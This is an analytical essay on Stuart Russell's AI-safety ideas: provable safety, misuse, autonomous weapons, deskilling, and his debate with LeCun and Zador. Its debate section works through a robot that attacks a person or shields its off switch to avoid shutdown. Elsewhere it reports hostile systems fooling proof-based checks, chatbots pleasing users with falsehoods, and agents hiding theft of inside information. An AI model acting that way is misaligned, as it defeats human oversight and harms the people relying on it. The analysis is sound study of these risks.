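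Russell continued to expect breakthroughs for longer. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, also from February, he said he had never believed that making language models larger would produce real intelligence. Sinha's *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed* reports that he saw about a 75 per cent chance that the companies' effort to match human abilities in every area would fail for technical reasons. But in November he said that AI of this kind might be one to four years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports the same estimate and his claim that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days. He may simply expect the missing breakthroughs to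 come soon. But a machine built within a few years would probably rely heavily on current training methods, so inner alignment would be a problem for it.

### Proving that an opaque machine is safe

A proof might avoid this difficulty by checking what a machine does, whatever is going on inside it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of methods along these lines. Russell was one of the 17 authors. Their methods need:

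- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a system that designs medicines, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule can be. The verifier would check each design, and nobody would make a molecule that failed. It would not matter how the developers had trained the system or whether anyone understood it.

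Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot give enough confidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. If a self-driving car travels a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of travelling that far without a failure. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4 per cent.

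The guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is narrower than the one Russell hoped for in the book. A machine that follows his first principle can always try to do better, whereas a machine must be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep pushing for more. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which encodes everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. A machine could meet a level 3 specification and be useless, but its designers would have far less to get right.

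Even a modest specification can be hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, designers need a definition of harm and a model of everything that might happen when someone follows the advice. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which again requires understanding what is inside the machine.

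Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Their main reply is that the guarantee can include doubts about the model. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent over 1,000 steps but about 37 per cent over a million. The true risk could be much lower, since an error in the model may not cause harm, but the proof cannot guarantee a lower risk.

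Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can check. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that designers could avoid predicting exactly what people will do by proving that the machine is safe for every behaviour in a broad set. This would restrict what the machine can do. For example, if the set includes people drinking cleaning fluid, a household robot might not be allowed to hand anyone the bottle.

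Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They called mathematical proof humanity's most powerful means of controlling hostile AI, because even the most powerful system cannot prove a false theorem. In their plan, chips would run AI programs only with a safety certificate, and DNA synthesis machines would operate only with a proof of safety. But a hostile system could get past these checks with a correct proof about a mistaken world model, much as the rowhammer attack does not invalidate the theorem about cell 2.

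If Anyone Builds It rejects the demand for proof altogether. It argues that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that society should take justified risks without one. It also predicts, however, that building superintelligence with present knowledge would kill everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues could answer that they ask only for a limit on the probability of harm. But that limit depends on ε, an estimate about the real world that no theorem can supply. Their approach has the advantage of making such estimates explicit, so other people can challenge them.

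### What Russell asked for in 2026

By 2026 Russell was demanding guarantees from the companies that build language models. In New Delhi in February, he said that making systems capable first and adding safety later does not work, particularly because training on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe". Mint (2026) reports that he compared AI with European nuclear plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. Some AI companies put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, he said, and engineers had told him 60 or 70 per cent, so the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That factor is too large, because even certain extinction would be only 10 million times the nuclear limit. He was also comparing an annual limit, based on engineering analysis, with guesses about a single event. Still, anyone who took even the lowest guess seriously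 would agree that the risk was far too high.

Russell told Sinha that a moratorium on development could be very short, because it could end as soon as someone built a safe system. He thought it would be difficult to say exactly what counts as safe, so he proposed starting with obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself without control, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. These prohibitions are much closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' limited specifications than to the theorem in the book. Russell acknowledged that the prohibitions would be very difficult to enforce while nobody understood how the systems worked.

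In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the industry slow down, and compared this to a safety car in Formula 1. Russell disliked the comparison. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports him saying that a new aircraft enters service when it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He told NDTV that he wanted "a barrier across the track", which a company could cross only by demonstrating that its system was safe, and he thought Amodei's essay recognised the need for one. He also called for "cast-iron guarantees" that nobody could build a system beyond human control. Aircraft certification is a more realistic standard than the book's theorem because it combines calculation with testing. But it relies on a mature understanding of how aircraft fail, and Russell does not think anyone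 understands language models that well.

In an October interview with The Information, as translated in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said that machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what people want are unattainable. He also regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014, and rejected the idea that alignment is a single step after which people can leave a machine to run on its own. These statements are more limited than the interview's headline, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which gave the impression that he had given up. They are consistent with the book's second principle.

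In November, Russell told Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, in *TI pioneer*, that chatbots learn to please their users even when the answer is false. He still suggested that a system should never be completely sure of its goal and, when it lacks information, should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. But he also wanted a cryptographically protected shutdown code that a dangerous system could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he suggested building a permanent lock into the chips for software that people can download and alter. Such a switch is much closer to what Ryan Carey asked for than to the off-switch game, because it is supposed to work even when the machine's reasoning about people is wrong.

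Russell also told ERR that researchers understand current training in broad outline but have little detailed theory of it. He compared training a neural network to adjusting a logic circuit, and pointed out that people stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they had programming languages. Researchers don't train programs the same way because a small change usually breaks a program, so a computer can't improve it gradually. He wondered whether someone could design a language in which programs survived small changes and got steadily better. It might be easier to prove things about such programs than about neural networks, but the language is still hypothetical, and he thinks universities should work on it.

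## Misuse, autonomous weapons and human dependence on machines

A machine could serve its owner exactly as Russell's principles require and still help that owner commit a crime. In the off-switch game, only a plan's value to Harriet, the human, counts. If Robbie, the robot, proposes emptying Ivan's bank account and Harriet is a thief, she will say yes. Robbie's deference protects Harriet from Robbie's mistakes but does not protect Ivan. A thief would not buy a machine that gave equal weight to everyone's preferences, because it would refuse to carry out the theft.

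Rohin Shah noted that automated surveillance, blackmail and autonomous weapons remain possible even when AI does what its owner wants. The same is true of enfeeblement, a slower danger in which people hand over so much to machines that they can no longer manage without them.

### Surveillance, blackmail and fake evidence

Russell's chapter on misuse starts with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which kept files on most of the country's households. By some estimates, more than a quarter of working-age adults were informants, and the paper records ran to 20 billion pages. The Stasi had more information than it could process. AI removes that limit. Software can interpret speech, text and video continuously, so a government could use it to watch every citizen all day. Companies in free countries already collect enough data on people's purchases, calls and movements to build a fairly complete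 picture of their lives.

Surveillance also makes blackmail easy. A program that reads someone's messages can find something they want to hide, write to them and demand money. Money is an ideal reward signal for reinforcement learning because the program can measure exactly how well each threat worked. When Russell raised this possibility with a computer security expert in 2015, the expert told him it was already happening. Delilah, the first blackmail program to attract wide publicity, came to light in July 2016.

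A subtler way to control people is to change what they believe. Advertisers and propagandists have always tried this, but a modern system can tailor a message to one person, track whether and for how long they read it, and use the result to improve the next message. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people, let almost anyone produce evidence of things that never happened, and large numbers of false accounts can then spread it.

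Governments could also shape behaviour directly, by scoring citizens and rewarding or punishing them. Russell objects that this repeats the mistake of the standard model, with people in place of machines. Officials choose a measure of good behaviour, and citizens learn to optimise it, as universities have learned to optimise their rankings. Visiting a sick friend in hospital would then mean no more than stopping at a red light.

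Russell proposes a right to "mental security", meaning a right to a largely true information environment. He knows that this is in tension with free speech and that nobody wants a Ministry of Truth, so most of his suggestions would make lying more expensive or truth easier to check. Ratings are much less biased on hotel sites that accept reviews only from paying guests, because a fake review costs the price of a stay. Notaries already vouch for property records in many countries, and licensed fact-checkers might do something similar for news. He would also like penalties for faking recordings of real people.

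### Lost work

The same chapter covers unemployment, which can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Russell explains the disagreement about it with a story about house painters. If the only brush is one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of person-years and nobody hires a painter. Wider brushes bring the price down, more people want their houses painted, and employment rises. Once most people who want a painted house have one, further improvements reduce the number of painters needed. With a team of robots equivalent to a brush 100 metres wide, one supervisor could finish a house in an hour.

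Optimists and pessimists can therefore both cite real examples, from occupations on different sides of the peak. The number of bank tellers in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010, despite cash machines, but about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs over the next six years. Russell expects most industries to end up on the falling side. He reports that economists' attempts to measure the offsetting effects, such as customers spending their savings on other things, have generally been inconclusive.

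If machines take over routine physical and mental labour, people can still sell services that others want from a human being, such as coaching, teaching and company. Much of this work pays badly, and Russell thinks one reason is that nobody really knows how to do it well. Orthopaedic surgeons earn a lot because centuries of research into the body allow them to fix broken bones reliably. The science of how to make somebody's life happier is much weaker. He wants universities to develop it and expects this to take decades. A universal basic income would keep people fed in the meantime, but he doubts that most people could be content without something to strive for.

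### Did Russell overstate the harms?

Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, found some of these misuses worrying and others exaggerated. He wrote in 2020 that deepfakes had been available for a couple of years and that the worst result had been a few teenagers making pornography. He did not see why a forged video should be more dangerous than a forged photograph or memo. He thought the best-known cases of algorithmic bias mostly showed that a program cannot satisfy conflicting definitions of fairness at once, which people can't do either. He also cited studies that found no sign that social media increased support for right-wing populism, and thought the evidence still did not show that automation was destroying jobs.

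Alexander admitted that a careful reader would find most of these qualifications in the book, including Russell's point that the definitions of fairness conflict. His deeper complaint was that the chapter used familiar alarms about AI to prepare readers to accept that superintelligence would cause more trouble. He thought this was very effective but worried that it would backfire if the small alarms turned out to be false. Zack Davis, a commenter on the *Book Review*, made the simpler argument that writers should instead present the evidence that actually convinced them, so that readers can judge it for themselves.

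None of this affects the argument about fixed objectives, which doesn't depend on deepfakes existing. Whether Alexander was right about the harms still matters, though, and there is now evidence on two of his examples.

Alexander was right about some of the political fears over deepfakes. In July 2025, the Associated Press reported that someone had used AI to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. An official told the agency that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The case resembles Alexander's example of a forged order from the president. It suggests that officials do not act on a message just because the voice sounds right, though one failed case is weak evidence about what a better forger could do.

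Alexander correctly predicted that AI would be misused for pornography, but he was wrong to treat this as trivial. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and could not tell how many showed real people who had not agreed to it. Even if only a small fraction did, this is a serious harm on a scale that forgers with Photoshop never approached.

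The other example is radicalisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 volunteers who used X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, software moved hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up some volunteers' feeds and down others'. People who saw fewer of these posts became about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became cooler by a similar amount.

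So the order of a feed can change political feelings, which supports part of Russell's account. The change was small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. Because the researchers chose the order themselves, the experiment does not confirm Russell's more striking claim, that a company's algorithm learns to make users extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. Alexander's doubts about that claim still seem reasonable.

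### Weapons that need no supervision

Russell treats autonomous weapons as a more serious misuse than any of these. He defines them, as the United Nations does, as weapons that "locate, select, and eliminate human targets without human intervention". Such weapons do not have to be conscious or even very clever. They need no more autonomy than a chess program, which has the mission of winning and decides for itself which pieces to move and which to take. The German government once stated that an autonomous weapon must be able to develop self-awareness, which Russell compares to saying that a missile isn't a missile unless it travels faster than light.

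Some autonomous weapons already existed when Russell wrote the book. Israel's Harop is a drone with a ten-foot wingspan and a 50-pound warhead. It circles over an area for up to six hours, searching for targets that meet a given criterion, such as a radar signal typical of air defences, and destroys what it finds. Russell thought engineers could soon combine small drones, cameras and face recognition into a cheap weapon against people. He had heard that the Swiss defence department had built and tested one.

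Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons is that they are scalable. In computing, a process is scalable if doing a million times more of it takes only a million times more hardware. Google, for example, answers billions of searches a day without needing a person to handle each one. Rifles and remotely piloted drones do not scale this way because each one needs a person to operate it, so killing a million people with them takes an army. Autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, so a small group with enough money could kill as many people. Russell therefore counts them as weapons of mass destruction.

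Russell thinks autonomous weapons would in some ways suit an attacker better than nuclear weapons. They leave buildings intact and can pick out victims by age, uniform, skin colour or visible signs of religion. Their use could also escalate without crossing an obvious line. Countries have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, partly by luck, and everyone would know if that changed. An attack with small drones could grow from a hundred deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without any single step looking decisive. Russell does not expect such weapons to take over the world by themselves, but a superintelligent machine in conflict with people could use them to carry out physical attacks.

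In November 2017, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make. In it, a salesman demonstrates a palm-sized drone that flies at a dummy's forehead and fires an explosive charge. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill senators and student activists. Russell appears at the end and says that the film shows the result of combining technologies that already exist. Campaigners screened the film for diplomats in Geneva.

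Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He accepted that someone could build the drone but rejected the rest of the film's story. For it to happen, he argued, governments would have to mass-produce the drone as a weapon of mass destruction, lose control of large numbers to terrorists, and fail to develop any defence, when even netting stops a small drone. This is a good objection to the plot, but it is less effective against Russell's argument, which holds if even one government is willing to use the weapons on people who have no defences.

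Supporters of autonomous weapons also make a humanitarian case. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do. That may be true when a lawful army fights other soldiers, but the more reliably a weapon kills only its chosen targets, the more useful it is to someone who wants to kill dissidents. A stronger objection to a ban is that inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because a software update might turn a human-controlled drone into an autonomous one.

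### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively harmful or indiscriminate. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 76 states, including a majority of the convention's members, wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. An expert group had also finished a report that set out possible elements of such an agreement and affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

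Support was wider still at the UN General Assembly in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations and five voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. But The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) explains that the Geneva convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

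The convention's members hold a review conference only every five years, and the latest began on 16 November. Campaigners wanted it to approve a year of treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled, and the final session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The expert group will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was "still open". Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down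 the road".

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people directly, and restricts the rest, A News reports. This would prohibit the palm-sized drone in *Slaughterbots*, while a weapon like the Harop, when used against radars, might remain legal with restrictions. The proposal fits Russell's argument well, because weapons that target people are the ones he expects to scale into mass killing. But the states that voted against negotiations include some of the leading developers, and a treaty without them would do little to stop the competition he describes.

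### Dr. Evil

Russell also considered how to stop people from building dangerous machines. In 2019 he thought it was too early for a law requiring AI to be safe and controllable, because nobody could say precisely what those words meant. He suggested that once researchers had a working method for making AI safe and controllable, they could turn it into software templates, and a program would have to fit one before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet. Apple already tests software before selling it in its App Store, and drug companies have to run clinical trials. He expected software companies to resist such a requirement, and hoped it would not take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to change their minds.

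The villain Russell calls Dr. Evil will ignore the templates. Unusually, Russell worries less that a criminal's plan will succeed than that the criminal will lose control of a badly designed machine with an evil objective and access to weapons. If he is right, even a criminal has a selfish reason to want a safe design. But people who write malware seldom seem to worry about where it ends up, and one careless person may be enough to cause such a loss of control.

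Efforts to police software have a poor record. Russell cites an estimate that cybercrime had over two billion victims and cost around $600 billion a year. Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial superintelligent machines to find and destroy malicious ones. Russell would use whatever tools are available, but he is not reassured by the thought of people sheltering in bunkers while superintelligences fight overhead. He would rather stop malicious systems early, starting with an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on the subject. He hopes this would also spread the idea that releasing an uncontrolled AI is as suicidal as creating a pandemic.

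By 2026 Russell was putting more weight on hardware. He told ERR that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, might within a year be so capable that releasing them would be like handing weapons to billions of people. He wanted locks built into chips because users can strip out a model's safeguards and ask for help with a biological weapon, and nobody can stop copies from spreading. He also warned that people who tell AI agents to make money for them may lead the agents to steal inside information and trade on it, which he thought could cause a global economic crash. He said agents had so far been as naive about stealing information as children breaking into a bank, but would eventually learn to hide what they had done.

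### When nobody needs to learn

Enfeeblement can happen without anyone misusing machines. Russell estimates that more than 100 billion people have ever lived and that they have spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. They had to, because books store knowledge but can't use it, and a civilisation lasts only if each generation learns how to run it. Machines that can run it by themselves would remove the practical reason to learn, and once a generation has grown up without the knowledge, there may be nobody left to teach the next.

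Russell's model for human dependence on machines is E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops". In the story, people rely on a worldwide Machine that meets all their needs. They avoid meeting face to face and spend their time on something like video calls and online lectures. They understand less and less about how the Machine works, and engineering turns into ritual. When the Machine begins to break down, nobody can repair it. The main character, Kuno, sees what is happening but can only tell people about a time when they lived differently.

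Russell accepts that machines serving people's preferences would sometimes refuse to help, as in the shoelace example, because people value their independence. But he thinks people might overrule the machines. Each person has little reason to spend years learning what a machine already knows, and if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy even though nobody wanted that. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, like a pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal.

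Russell's third principle makes this harder. If people choose the easy option every day, their behaviour is evidence that they prefer it. To conclude that they would rather stay capable, the machine has to treat thousands of daily choices as mistakes and give more weight to occasional regret. It might be right, but it would be overruling people for their own good on conflicting evidence.

Russell concludes that the solution to human dependence on machines is cultural, not technical. He wants a movement that teaches people to value ability and independence over comfort, which he compares to a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. He calls this "human preference engineering on a global scale" and says people might need superintelligent machines to help. This is awkward because he criticises recommendation algorithms for changing what people want. He would need a way to tell good preference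 engineering from bad, and the first principle doesn't provide one because it takes preferences as they are.

### Evidence of lost skills

Researchers have begun to measure how people's skills change when AI takes over part of a task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

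That is a drop of about a fifth in a few months, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the patients were different in the two periods, and something else may have changed too, such as the doctors' workload. The researchers could not tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

An experiment in a Turkish high school gives stronger causal evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned classes to groups. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) followed nearly a thousand students through four mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help, and some with only their books and notes. The students then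 took an exam without AI.

| Practised with | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The ordinary chatbot did harm because many students asked it for the answer. Russell told ERR that children's independent ability falls at a frightening rate when they delegate demanding mental work, and that a useful machine teacher should motivate them and not just supply answers. The experiment supports both points, although hints only prevented the loss and did not make the students better at mathematics than their classmates. It also suggests that design can solve part of a problem Russell left to culture. But these students used the version they were given, and a student choosing at home, the night before homework is due, may well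 prefer the one that gives the answer.

Both studies are about people losing a skill they were still expected to have. Neither covers changes over a generation or the loss of skills that nobody needs any more, which is what worried Russell. People have given up many skills, such as navigating by the stars, with little regret, but Russell argues that giving up nearly all of them at once would be different, and no short study can test that.

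### Losing influence without losing skill

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if they kept all their abilities. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could fill nearly all these roles more cheaply, institutions would keep going without human participation and have less reason to do what people want.

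People could lose their influence over society without any machine rebelling or any single decision looking like a mistake. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated firms depends less on its citizens, and some oil states already show how little a government may need to listen to people it doesn't tax. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses can reinforce each other. For instance, voters might normally use the state to restrain companies, but not if automated companies have more influence than voters do over the state and over what voters read.

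The argument describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast it would work. It also holds only if AI replaces people almost everywhere, since a group that institutions still depend on keeps some bargaining power. And people would see at least part of it coming while they could still vote. If machines worked for individual people, they could warn their owners and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against competitive pressure, which rewards whoever delegates most. Russell's assistance game does little to settle the question. Robbie could defer to Harriet for her whole life, and she might still have no influence over her bank, her employer or her government, each of which would have machines of its own.

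## The dispute with Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador over self-preservation

Russell's principles address a problem that many of his colleagues did not think existed. *Human Compatible* has a chapter on their arguments, "The Not-So-Great Debate", in which he says he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. Around the time the book came out, he argued publicly with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador about whether a machine would try to stay switched on if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

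### Russell's answers to his colleagues

Russell adapted the chapter for the magazine IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He thinks some of the sceptics' arguments hardly deserve an answer. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* notes that the book puts such arguments under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks".

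Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a more sophisticated argument. He considers it meaningless to call a machine smarter than humans because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. The reply works because one side can gain control without being better at everything.

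A report from the AI100 organisation claimed that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He pointed out that the report gave no evidence, and suspected that its writers were defending their field against what they saw as an attack.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that when to start work depends on how long a solution will take, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because humanity is already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Russell likens this to planning to move everyone to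 Mars without considering what they will breathe.

The asteroid comparison shows that being far off in time is not enough reason to ignore a risk. It is less effective against a sceptic who expects early work to be wasted, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but in 2019 nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work.

Other critics accused people like Russell of opposing AI. Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnoses. Russell replied that nuclear safety engineers are not against electricity, and that ignoring a risk can also destroy the benefits. From 1991 to 2010, for example, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before the Chernobyl disaster. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious risk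 from AI. Russell answered that a safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, as he was doing.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Melanie Mitchell later made a related argument about common sense. Russell replied that the machine might understand the problems and still disregard them because its objective did not include them.

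Alexander thought Russell was right to be so dismissive, because Russell was defending the modest claim that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe people should worry about that. A sceptic can accept this claim and still deny that such a machine would resist its owners, which was roughly LeCun's position.

### Horns, elephants and testosterone

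In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published on Scientific American's blog network on 26 September 2019, Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence helped our ancestors gain status and reproduce, but it is only a means of pursuing goals and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave animals the goals of surviving and reproducing. Machines have not gone through it, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

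Zador and LeCun use examples from other intelligent animals to argue that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun do expect AI to cause serious harm, including new kinds of warfare, lost jobs and greater inequality, but they think the machines will remain under human command and people will be responsible for the harm.

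The essay and *Human Compatible* agree that intelligence does not supply goals and that people have to choose them, but Russell disagrees about what follows. The fact that evolution produces survival instincts does not show that only evolution can produce the same behaviour, just as the evolution of birds does not show that only evolved things can fly. The animal examples are also weak evidence about machines. Elephants and orangutans show that an intelligent creature need not seek dominance, but Russell's argument is about staying switched on, and both animals try to stay alive.

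The essay also does not address whether machines might pick up a desire to survive by imitating people. Russell was arguing by 2026 that they might, but his 2019 argument does not require the machine to have such a desire.

### The coffee robot on Facebook

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace collected the exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the idea, behind Russell's line about fetching the coffee, that subgoals such as staying switched on help with almost any objective. One commenter, Elliot Olds, told LeCun that he had never seen him address this idea.

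Russell then described a very simple Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan is to press the button first, however small the chance that the person will act. The robot doesn't need hatred or a survival instinct to do this. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" that nobody could answer.

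Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five reasons:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, so people can turn it off.
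- Only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine behaved badly.
- Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person.
- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would always win if it had similar computing power.

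Zador objected to a different step, asking why attacking the person should be the best plan. Unless the robot was all-powerful, other people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If it was all-powerful, it could choose from endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

To compare what the replies achieve, suppose coffee is worth 1 to the robot and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off on the way. In the second version below, attacking the person carries a 5 per cent chance that others will stop the robot. In the third, the designers subtract 10 for attacking anyone. The fourth keeps that penalty but lets the robot shield its switch.

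| Version of the problem | Leave the person alone | Attack the person | Shield the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1 | Not available |
| Others may retaliate | 0.99 | 0.95 | Not available |
| Penalty for attacking | 0.99 | −9 | Not available |
| Penalty, with a shield available | 0.99 | −9 | 1 |

Zador and LeCun are right that a small change can make attacking the person a bad plan. Russell's "however small" also holds only if pressing the button loses no reward. If pressing it delayed the coffee enough to lose 2 per cent of the reward, the robot would leave the person alone. But in every version the robot still gains from staying on, and it will protect its switch as soon as it has another way to do so that loses little reward. Zador therefore concedes much of Russell's argument by bringing up the force field. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody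 can switch off.

LeCun thought simple terms in the objective would prevent all such behaviour. He said Russell's argument was like warning that cars without brakes would kill people: "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Richard Mallah, another participant, answered that there are too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

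LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in objectives, and again pointed to orangutans. This is hard to apply to Russell's robot, which has no separate drive to protect its switch. Protecting the switch matters exactly as much as it helps the robot get the coffee. In the example above, that benefit is 0.01, which would be enough for a robot that always takes the best action to protect the switch, though a less exact optimiser might not.

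Zador later compared the murderous coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not natural. The comparison is a reasonable response to the worry that a robot would attack people, but a weaker one to the worry that it would shield its off switch, which is a much more ordinary way to avoid an interruption.

### Correcting mistakes in time

Trying to find the real disagreement, Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem of misaligned objectives, while Russell was unwilling to take that risk with human survival. Neither side endorsed the figure, but both could have accepted it and still disagreed about how much work to do. If failure killed eight billion people, a 0.1 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of eight million lives.

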